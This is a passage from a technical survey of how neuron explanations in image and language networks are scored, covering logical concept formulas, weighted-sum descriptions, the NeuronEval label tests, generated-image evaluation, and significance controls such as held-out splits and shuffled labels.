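For unit 30, the optimal search finds a more specific formula, tables in dining rooms, and the gain is fairly large. La Rosa and Gilpin report that beam search often misses combinations with AND and AND NOT. For unit 41, however, the optimal search replaces rubble and meat with pink mountains for a gain of only 0.0004. The two formulas would give a reader quite different ideas of the neuron. A slightly different set of photographs might well reverse which one scores higher, so it is hard to see why the higher-scoring formula should count as the better explanation.

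Even a perfect search chooses and scores formulas on the same images, so it finds the formula that best fits the probing dataset, including any coincidences in it. La Rosa and Gilpin don't score their formulas on other images.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the algorithm only on convolutional networks. Applying it to image transformers would first require an agreed way to map activations onto pixels. The search slows down for neurons that match nothing in particular, because many formulas then have similar scores. They suggest using beam search first and looking for the optimum only when a neuron appears interpretable. The search is also slow on data like Mu and Andreas's sentence pairs, where few or no items carry just one label, so nearly everything depends on the looser estimates. It is still unknown how far beam search falls short of the optimum on text.

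### NOT clauses that no image tests

La Rosa and Gilpin call part of an explanation "unverified" if no picture in the dataset could contradict it, as with the ball pits in dining rooms. When the two searches disagree about a neuron, their formulas have the same concepts and IoU but different logic in 17% of cases for ResNet-18, 2% for AlexNet and 27% for DenseNet-161.

Unit 91 of ResNet-18 is a subtler case. Beam search returns "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky", and the optimal search returns "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", with the same IoU of 0.0611. "Pasture" is a scene label that covers the whole picture, so removing the sky leaves the ground. "Tent" is an object label, and presumably no pixel is labelled both "tent" and "sky", so excluding sky removes no tent pixels. A reader of the first formula could still conclude that the neuron ignores tents seen against the sky.

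Researchers can find these clauses by counting, for each concept that a NOT applies to, how many of its pixels also carry the excluded label. If there are none, the clause is untested for that concept. Adding "AND NOT blue" to "(water OR river)" changed the IoU, so some of the water or river pixels must be blue. The score alone doesn't show whether they belong to the water, the rivers or both.

### Weighted sums instead of logic

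All these formulas treat a neuron as either on or off, and most describe only its strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a neuron's effect those activations account for. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on the ImageNet validation images. The 0.2% of images that activate a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Strongly activating images matter more than average ones, but most of a neuron's effect comes from images outside the top 10%.

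Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts how strongly it will fire:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet) + …

P(dog) is the probability that the image contains a dog. It comes either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. An image neuron's activation here is its average over the whole image, so the description does not capture where in the image the neuron fires.

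Oikarinen and Weng randomly divide the probing images into 70% for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. They fit a regression on the first part, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Then they build a short list from the concepts with the largest weights, refitting the weights each time they add one. They keep a concept only if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual activation on the validation images by more than 0.02, and they stop at ten concepts. The final test uses simulation scoring, a method first used for language models, in which a different SigLIP model predicts the activations on the remaining images from the finished description alone.

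The design includes safeguards that the formula studies lack. An extra concept has to prove useful on images that did not set its weight, and the reported score comes from images that played no part in either step. These are the average correlations across all neurons in the second-to-last layer (for the two transformers, the MLP neurons of the last block):

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect (one concept) | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP | Concepts per neuron (SigLIP) |
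|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet (transformer) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet (transformer) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-and-text model to find a concept for the images that activate a neuron most strongly, was the best of the earlier methods in every network. Network Dissection reached 0.12 and 0.20 on the two ResNets. The older methods can miss some of what a neuron responds to. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, and only the weighted sum includes both.

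In an appendix test, Oikarinen and Weng skipped the step-by-step selection and took the concepts with the largest weights. Going from four concepts to five raised the test correlation on ResNet-50 from 0.355 to 0.377 with SigLIP and from 0.296 to 0.314 with human labels, so the longer description predicted new images slightly better. This benefit doesn't extend to every network. In the transformers, the 0.02 rule usually stopped the list after one or two concepts.

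The results don't show that weighted sums beat logical formulas. Oikarinen and Weng did not include Mu and Andreas's formulas in the comparison, and the methods they did include give each neuron one description, while a weighted sum can have ten concepts. The scoring also favors weighted sums because their concepts are chosen by correlation, whereas Network Dissection chooses concepts by their overlap with the top activations. Using a SigLIP model as the judge further helps the SigLIP version. With a judge from another model family, its score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, although it was still the highest.

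*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ranks one-concept and longer explanations separately to account for their difference in length, using the same kind of simulation. Weighted sums came first in both groups, so their lead doesn't come from length alone. INVERT, which joins class labels with logical operators, also did well.

Weighted sums can't express everything that logical formulas can. "Table AND dining room" excludes a table in an office, whereas a weighted sum of the two concepts still predicts some activation for it. La Rosa and Gilpin also object to ranking the two approaches, because a score for a whole image can't show whether the neuron fires on the table or on the wall behind it. Location matters more in earlier layers, and the SigLIP version's correlation falls there, to 0.23 in the first block of ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng argue that sums use the full range of activations and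 are much faster to find, at about four seconds per neuron.

The hardest test in Oikarinen and Weng's paper replaces a neuron's real activation with the predicted one and measures how far the network's loss moves from its original value. A score of 1 means the prediction is a perfect substitute, and 0 means it is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The SigLIP version of their method scored 0.073 across the last block of ResNet-50, against 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect. They think better descriptions and a better simulator would help, but they suspect that much of the difficulty is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

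## Which scores detect an explanation that is too broad or too narrow?

For just over half of the ResNet-18 neurons that Makinwa and colleagues examined, IoU was higher for a three-concept formula and detection accuracy was higher for a single concept. This disagreement comes from the scores themselves, so testing more neurons wouldn't resolve it. To judge a score, we need cases where we already know which description is better. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) created such cases by making correct descriptions worse, then checked which of 18 scores went down.

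### Two lists and a way to compare them

The NeuronEval framework reduces an evaluation to two lists of numbers, each with one entry per input. The activation vector holds the neuron's activation on each input. The concept vector holds a 1 if the described concept is present in the input, a 0 if it isn't, or a probability in between. A score is any formula that compares the two lists. The inputs can be whole images, pixels, sentences or tokens, and the description can be one concept or a long formula that combines several, because the score uses only the description's list of values.

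Evaluations of this kind differ in the score, the source of the concept vector (annotators, crowd workers or a model), the size of the inputs, and the probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the probing dataset should not overlap with the one used to find the explanation.

Many scores first divide the activations into firing and not firing, for example by counting the top 0.5% as firing. Each input is then a hit (H) if the neuron fires and the concept is present, a miss (M) if the concept is present but the neuron doesn't fire, unexplained (U) if the neuron fires without the concept, or quiet (Q) if the neuron doesn't fire and the concept is absent.

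| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | H ÷ (H + U) | share of the neuron's activations on which the concept is present |
| Precision | H ÷ (H + M) | share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires |
| IoU | H ÷ (H + M + U) | hits as a share of all inputs with an activation, the concept or both |
| F1 | 2H ÷ (2H + M + U) | harmonic mean of recall and precision |
| Accuracy | (H + Q) ÷ (H + M + U + Q) | share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree |

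F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order. Here, recall and precision measure how well the description predicts the neuron. Some researchers instead measure how well the neuron predicts the concept, which swaps the two names. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses the swapped names, although the same three people wrote the NeuronEval paper.

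The remaining scores can use graded values:

- Correlation measures whether activation and concept value rise and fall together. For each input, multiply the activation's distance from its mean by the concept value's distance from its mean. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1.
- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the means.
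- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, compares every firing input with every non-firing one. It is the share of pairs in which the firing input has the higher concept value, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.
- Inverse AUC compares every input that has the concept with every input that lacks it. It is the share of pairs in which the first has the higher activation.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, lowers a cut-off on the concept value step by step. At each step it multiplies the increase in recall by the current precision, and it adds up the results.
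- Mean activation difference, or MAD, is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a neuron that fires only for pets. In a probing dataset of six pictures, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
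| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Of recall, precision and IoU, only IoU ranks "pet" above all three of these explanations.

### Removing half of the labels, then doubling them

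The two tests generalize this example. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept vector. The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test keeps all the 1s and changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the concept is about twice as common, which makes the description too broad.

They then recalculate the score and count the neurons for which it falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

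The real neurons came from eight settings in image and language models. In most settings, the correct concept is clear from the network's design, as with an output neuron that stands for one ImageNet class or one token. Two settings used hidden neurons, whose function nobody knows for certain, so the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct. This may have biased the comparison slightly toward IoU.

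The table gives the average results on real neurons for the most widely used scores.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
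| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |

Of the 18 scores, only the first five pass. Eleven fail, and Oikarinen and colleagues call the results for the other two inconclusive.

Recall can't fall in the extra-labels test, because adding labels can turn unexplained inputs into hits but can't remove existing hits. Precision falls about half the time in the missing-labels test. Deleting labels at random removes roughly the same fraction of hits and false positives, so precision rises or falls by chance.

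IoU and F1 had one weak result that doesn't show in the averages. For the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, both scores fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing, against 99% for correlation. A likely reason is that the threshold made the neurons fire on far fewer images than contain the concept. Suppose a neuron fires on 20 images, 16 of them hits, and the concept appears in 100. The IoU is 16/104, or 0.154. With half of the labels gone, about 8 hits and 42 misses remain, and the IoU is 8/62, or 0.129. A drop that small can disappear by chance, depending on which labels the test deletes. The same can happen with Network Dissection-style image neurons, whose masks cover 0.5% of the pixels while a scene label covers whole pictures. For such neurons, IoU behaves much like precision.

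Real descriptions don't gain or lose labels at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced the random extra labels with the next broader category, and the random half with the largest subcategory. On ImageNet neurons, the same five scores passed. Recall still never fell for descriptions that were too broad, and precision fell for 44% of neurons when the description was too narrow. AUC detected 52% of the errors, up from 17% with random labels.

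### Why rare activations cause the failures

Take a simulated neuron that fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, exactly those that contain its concept. These are the scores for the correct concept vector, for one with 5 of the 10 labels removed, and for one with 10 wrong labels added:

| Score | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
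| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |

In the "too broad" column, half of the explanation's positive labels are wrong, but accuracy and AUC barely change. Both average over the 9,990 inputs on which the neuron is quiet. Almost any description of a rare concept agrees with the neuron on most of these inputs, and this one is wrong on only ten. IoU, F1 and precision ignore the quiet inputs that the explanation correctly leaves unlabeled, so the ten errors lower these scores much more.

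The problem mostly disappears with common concepts, except for recall and precision, which fail at any frequency. In the simulations, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by 0.5 if the neuron fires on half of the inputs, by 0.1 if it fires on a tenth, and by 0.001 if it fires on a thousandth. The pattern is the same in the real networks. Each ImageNet class appears in 0.1% of the images, and doubling the labels lowered AUC for only 30% of the output neurons in an ImageNet transformer. It lowered AUC for all of the neurons in a network trained to detect features of birds, where every concept appears in at least 5% of the photographs.

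Leaving out the quiet inputs has a cost, because a score that rests on few inputs is less precise. Yan and colleagues calculate how far a score measured on a probing dataset can stray from its true value. For accuracy, the margin that holds with probability 1 − δ is

margin = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that is about 0.014. For IoU, n counts only the inputs on which the neuron fires or the concept is present. If there are 20 of those, the margin is about 0.30. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is smaller. But a concept with only a handful of examples can't give a dependable IoU, however large the rest of the dataset. AUC has the same difficulty with rare concepts, so it offers no way out.

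Researchers often save money by scoring only a small sample of inputs. Top-and-random sampling takes half of the sample from the neuron's highest activations and the other half at random from the whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. With this sample, correlation failed the extra-labels test, although it was the best score on the full data. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the random half has about a 2.5% chance of containing any of the 10 wrong labels. In the simulations at that firing rate, the score fell in 2.7% of runs. When the sample misses the wrong labels, the score is mostly a comparison on the top activations, which is close to recall.

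Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains a puzzling result from Huang and colleagues, who tested explanations from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). These explanations had very high correlations under top-and-random sampling but fairly low F1 scores. Sampling more top activations doesn't bias the score if the calculation corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, weights each sampled input so that the result estimates the fit over all inputs. This costs about a thirtieth as much as uniform sampling.

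### Neurons whose function is known

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. It shows that a score reacts to an error, but not that the right description will score highest in a long list. The second part of the NeuronEval study examines this with neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier.

The researchers scored every neuron against every description on the list. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, that makes a million pairs, of which a thousand are correct. They then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the others, using AUPRC once more, this time to grade the scores. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives almost 0. These are averages over ten settings:

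| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.76 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 |

IoU passed and precision failed, but IoU's lead is tiny, largely because of the list of candidates. ImageNet's classes rarely contain one another, so a list of only those classes has few descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. With such a list, even recall reached 0.999 on an ImageNet transformer. When the researchers added 400 broader categories and neurons to match them, recall fell to 0.08, precision to 0.86, IoU to 0.88 and correlation only to 0.94.

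A search for concept formulas always involves choosing among nested candidates, such as "dog", "dog OR car" and "dog OR car OR bus". This is harder than choosing among separate classes, so results with separate classes make a weak score look better than it would be in such a search.

Scores that use graded activations did somewhat better than those that need a threshold, probably because one threshold rarely suits every neuron. When the labels came from SigLIP, a model that matches text with images, instead of from people, AUPRC ranked first in all three ImageNet and Places365 settings and correlation fell below it. The authors also warn that output neurons may differ from hidden ones, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the failures in the two label tests.

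They advise against cosine similarity despite its high ranking. When they added 1 to every activation in the bird network, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other score changed. Such a shift is irrelevant to the neuron's function, since the next layer can cancel it by adjusting a constant. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the mean.

### Too broad and too narrow in concept formulas

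Oikarinen and colleagues model a polysemantic neuron as an OR of several concepts, so a description that names only one of them is too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of cars, and on nothing else. The correct description is "dog OR car". The description "dog" still has a precision of 1, but its recall and IoU fall to 0.5.

Dropping a condition from an AND makes an explanation too broad, which lowers precision but not recall. If a neuron fires on all 100 pictures of flying birds and nothing else, in a dataset with 400 pictures of birds, the correct explanation is "bird AND flying". With "bird" alone, recall stays at 1, but precision and IoU fall to 0.25. Leaving out an AND NOT condition has the same effect.

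Recall can show that a formula needs its second OR concept, but it gives no reason to keep an AND NOT condition. People who look at a neuron's top images and judge whether a description fits are measuring recall, so their judgments have the same limit. If all the top images for Mu and Andreas's unit 483 showed water that isn't blue, raters would accept "water" as readily as "water AND NOT blue". To test the "NOT blue" part, they would have to see images of blue water that don't activate the neuron.

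Detection accuracy has the opposite weakness. Makinwa and colleagues define it using only images that match the description, so it is a precision score calculated per image. Suppose a neuron fires on 90 of 100 dog pictures, 60 of 100 car pictures and nothing else.

| Description | Detection accuracy | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| dog OR car | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Detection accuracy favours "dog", although that leaves 40% of the activations unexplained. When concepts never share an image, joining them with OR only averages their scores. Most formulas for ResNet-18 use OR, so part of the preference for short formulas that Makinwa and colleagues found must be a bias of the score. The rest may be justified, since the neuron sometimes hardly responds to the added concept, which is in the formula by coincidence. Detection accuracy can't distinguish these cases from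 ones where the neuron does respond to the added concept. It would also favour a longer formula if the extra part were a condition, because that would narrow the description.

Two papers also use the name "detection accuracy" for different calculations. La Rosa and colleagues define it as the share of the description's pixels on which the neuron fires, and call the version that counts images "samples coverage". If a scene label covers whole pictures and the neuron fires on a twentieth of each, the image version gives 1 and the pixel version gives 0.05. The choice of version can reverse a conclusion. When La Rosa and colleagues moved from single concepts to three-concept formulas on ResNet-18, the pixel version rose and the image version fell.

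IoU passes both label tests, but it can still fail to detect unneeded concepts that a search adds to an explanation. The extra-labels test adds labels at random, whereas a search tries a thousand concepts and keeps the one that happens to overlap best.

If a neuron fires often and its description is poor, adding even random labels tends to raise the IoU, so IoU would fail the extra-labels test. With correlation, adding random labels lowers any positive score on average, however often the neuron fires, because the labels are unrelated to the neuron. Correlation is therefore the safer choice for networks like Mu and Andreas's sentence classifier.

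### Testing a description on generated images

All of these scores need a concept vector, and free-form descriptions such as "a dog catching a frisbee" rarely match the labels in a dataset. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by generating pictures from the description. A text-to-image model draws 50 pictures for each description. The researchers run them through the network together with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images for the network's own task, and average each neuron's activations over the picture. They compare the two groups with inverse AUC, which they simply call AUC, and with a version of MAD:

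MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean on control pictures) ÷ standard deviation on control pictures

CoSy tested its procedure on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names had between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy can therefore tell a right answer from an unrelated one, but this check doesn't cover the much harder task of telling "dog" from "animal" or "corgi".

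Kopf and colleagues then compared three ways of describing hidden neurons, using 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. MILAN generates free-form descriptions with a captioning model, CLIP-Dissect selects from a list of words, and INVERT selects from the dataset's labels.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
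| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC in four networks and ties for the highest in a fifth, but it chooses its labels by AUC, which the authors say may favour it. CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD in five of the six networks. MILAN scores close to chance, partly because it returns phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. Its low scores may therefore reflect the generator as well as the descriptions. All methods did worse in earlier layers.

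INVERT can join labels with AND, OR and NOT, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one concept, so the comparison did not test concept formulas. It is also unclear how well an image generator would draw a formula such as "water or river, but not blue".

A more basic problem is that CoSy counts a picture as showing the concept only if it was generated from the description. It counts every control photograph as lacking the concept, even those that show it. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on every dog, and 5,000 of 50,000 control photographs show dogs. "Dog" is a perfect description, but if only the 50 generated pictures are labelled as dogs, its IoU would be 50/5,050, or about 0.01. Its Inverse AUC would be 0.95, because the generated dogs activate the neuron more strongly than the 45,000 other photographs and as strongly as the 5,000 photographs of dogs.

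Studies with generated pictures therefore tend to use inverse AUC or MAD, which react little to missing labels and so fail the missing-labels test. In the dog example, 50 generated corgis would activate the neuron just as strongly, so "corgi" would get the same 0.95 as "dog". CoSy is good at detecting descriptions that are wrong or too broad, but poor at detecting ones that are too narrow. For example, "dog" alone would score very well for a polysemantic neuron that responds to both dogs and cars.

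Oikarinen and colleagues suggest pairing such a test with one that has the opposite bias. Huang and colleagues, for instance, measured precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text, and combined them into F1. Another model could label the control photographs to fill in the missing labels. A third option is the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC. On simulated neurons, this score passed both label tests. On the hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, it fell for 99.9% of neurons when labels were added and for 89% when labels were missing, just below the 90% threshold.

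The choice of score has affected newer rankings too. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a description, generates pictures from it, measures the neuron's response and uses the result to propose a better description. This is close to optimising what CoSy measures, and LINE has the highest CoSy scores in all six networks tested, with an average AUC of 0.95 over 100 neurons per network.

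They also report a correlation across images between each neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the description. On the two networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect, a method that summarises captions of a neuron's top images, comes first by this measure:

| Network | Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | LINE | 0.93 | 0.051 |
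| ResNet-18, Places365 | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | LINE | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.057 |

The gap in correlation is small compared with the spread between neurons for ResNet-18, but harder to dismiss for ResNet-50. The correlations themselves are also very low, though some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because SigLIP's raw similarity is a noisy stand-in for a label. Even so, an AUC of 0.94 doesn't mean that a description predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to an ordinary photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoided AUC when choosing descriptions because it often reaches its maximum and can't distinguish good candidates from better ones.

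## Could the same explanation arise by chance or from the dataset?

A score such as IoU or correlation measures how well one description fits one neuron, regardless of how many other descriptions the researchers tried. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and a maximum length of three, there are about 15 billion candidate formulas. Even if none of them were related to the neuron, the best would fit the search images fairly well.

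### Why the winner of a large search looks good

Suppose an unrelated formula has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a certain score. If a researcher tests only one formula and it reaches that score, luck is an unlikely explanation. But among 15 billion unrelated formulas, about 15,000 would reach it. Many formulas share concepts and tend to get similar scores, so the number of independent tries is much smaller than 15 billion. Beam search also scores only tens of thousands of formulas per neuron, but it chooses them by extending the highest-scoring formulas so far, including any that scored well by chance.

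Comparing the highest-scoring explanation with a randomly chosen concept doesn't solve this. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, which introduced INVERT, a method that searches for formulas by AUC instead of IoU. They used an object-detection network whose output neurons have known meanings. The correct concepts had a mean IoU of 0.84 and a mean AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.008 and 0.50 for random wrong ones, so both scores can distinguish a correct concept from a random one. But a search picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, and the random AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.025. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 wrong concepts would reach an AUC of about 0.58.

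The problem is worse for rare concepts. INVERT's AUC (the inverse AUC described earlier) is the share of pairs in which an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. If only one image has the concept, this is the share of other images with a lower activation. For an unrelated concept, any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the best of 1,000 such concepts would have an AUC of about 0.999. A search can create rare concepts by joining common ones with AND.

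Bykov and colleagues searched the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 by AUC and by IoU, and calculated both scores for the winning formulas:

| Formula length | Search by AUC: AUC | Search by AUC: IoU | Search by IoU: AUC | Search by IoU: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.818 | 0.085 |

With only two concepts, the search by AUC finds formulas with almost perfect scores, but their IoU is close to zero. This is partly because AUC uses a neuron's average activation over an image, while IoU uses only its strongest pixels. The jump from 0.896 to 0.997 probably occurs because many two-concept formulas apply to just a handful of images. Bykov and colleagues note that an unrestricted search favours narrow explanations, and they let users set a minimum share of the dataset that a formula must cover.

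The search by IoU has the opposite result. As explanations get longer, IoU rises but AUC falls slightly. One layer earlier, the single concepts with the best IoU have a mean AUC of only 0.55, little better than guessing.

### A significance test for one formula

INVERT also includes a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test. Its p-value is the probability that an unrelated concept would have an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the explanation's. For one neuron in an image transformer, Bykov and colleagues report a p-value of 0.35 for a poor explanation and values below 0.005 for all of INVERT's explanations.

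Such a p-value is valid for a concept chosen before anyone looks at the neuron. Bykov and colleagues apply it to the best match from a search and don't correct for the number of candidates. Their ImageNet setup has 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. If a neuron had nothing to do with any of these 1,473 concepts, about seven would still have a p-value below 0.005, and the search would return whichever matched best by chance.

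The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of candidates. To see what it would demand, take a concept that appears in n images of a much larger dataset. If it is unrelated to the neuron, the standard deviation of its AUC is about

1 ÷ √(12n)

Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so the AUC expected by chance has a standard deviation of about 0.041. A p-value of 0.005 then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61. At a threshold of 0.05, the AUC would have to be about 0.67 after correcting for 1,473 candidates, and just under 0.8 after correcting for 15 billion formulas. An explanation with an AUC of 0.9 on 50 images would easily pass, so the correction would mainly remove weak matches.

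Better evidence for INVERT comes from output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Choosing among 1,000 ImageNet classes, INVERT found the right one for 73% of the neurons in a ResNet-18, 82% in GoogLeNet and 87% in DenseNet-161. Network Dissection was right for 19% or 20%, although it had to work with rectangular boxes instead of exact outlines. Random guessing would be right for 0.1%. A search by AUC can therefore find a real match when the list contains one, but the list may contain no correct label for a hidden neuron, and the search will still return a label.

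### Held-out images and shuffled labels

Researchers can split the images at random, search for a formula on one part and score the best one on the other. This removes the advantage of luck, however many formulas the search tried. Suppose "pavement" entered a formula because of one lucky photograph. The neuron has no reason to fire on pavement in new photographs, so adding the concept mostly makes the formula match places where the neuron doesn't fire, and the longer formula scores lower than the shorter one. Each photograph has to stay whole in the split, because neighbouring pixels from the same photograph would repeat the coincidence in the test. Very rare concepts remain a problem, since a concept that appears in five photographs may have only one or two left to test it on.

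Oikarinen and Weng used this kind of split for their weighted sums. Mu and Andreas, La Rosa and colleagues, and Bykov and colleagues report formula scores on the same images they used for the search.

Bykov and colleagues tested matches between neurons and single concepts on a new dataset. From Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, they took 46 classes that have a close equivalent in ImageNet. For each class, they picked the neuron with the highest AUC on the ImageNet equivalent, then used its activation as the score for that class in Caltech101. Without any training on Caltech101, this classified 40% to 62.5% of the images correctly in four networks. Guessing would get 2% right, and a final layer trained on Caltech101 got 92% to 98%. Many of the matches must be real, since coincidences in ImageNet would not carry over to another collection. But the test starts with a concept and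 picks a neuron for it, so it can't show whether a given neuron has a good description.

Shuffling the labels answers a different question: what score would the same search find if there were no connection between neuron and labels? For an image neuron, the procedure would be:

1. Keep the neuron's activations as they are, but give each photograph the complete set of concept masks from another, randomly chosen photograph.
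2. Run the full search again, with the same concepts, beam size and maximum length.
3. Record the score of the winning formula.
4. Repeat this B times and count how many of the shuffled winners score at least as high as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

Moving whole sets of masks preserves the size of each concept, its usual position in the picture and the concepts it appears with. If a neuron is most active in the middle of the picture and "bed" usually appears there, that overlap raises scores in the shuffled searches too. Because every shuffle repeats the search, the p-value accounts for the number of candidates without having to count them.

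*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this kind for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper produces a similar result with a language model with random weights, in which some activation patterns correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

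The paper also points out that B need not be large. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05, which makes the control practical for a sample of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues developed a faster beam search that takes less than two minutes per neuron, compared with more than an hour for the ordinary version. For 100 neurons with 20 shuffles each, the faster search would need less than three days on one graphics card, and the ordinary one about twelve weeks. Testing a whole layer again raises the problem of neurons passing by chance. If none of 512 neurons matched any concept, about 26 would still pass at the 0.05 level, so comparing all the real scores with all the shuffled ones is more informative. None of the formula studies described so far reports such a comparison.

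### Default labels in an untrained network

A higher score than with shuffled labels shows that a neuron responds to something in the pictures, but not that the network learned to do so. Even filters with random weights respond to colours and edges, and could get a label such as "blue" on new images as well as old ones. Identifying what the network learned requires a comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture.

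La Rosa and colleagues used this control for their five formulas per neuron, which they call Clustered Compositional Explanations. To set the five activation ranges, they apply k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values, to all of the neuron's non-zero activations. Besides IoU, they report activation coverage (recall), detection accuracy (precision counted in pixels) and samples coverage (precision counted in images), together with two further measures:

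- Explanation coverage is the share of images with activations in the range in which the two masks overlap.
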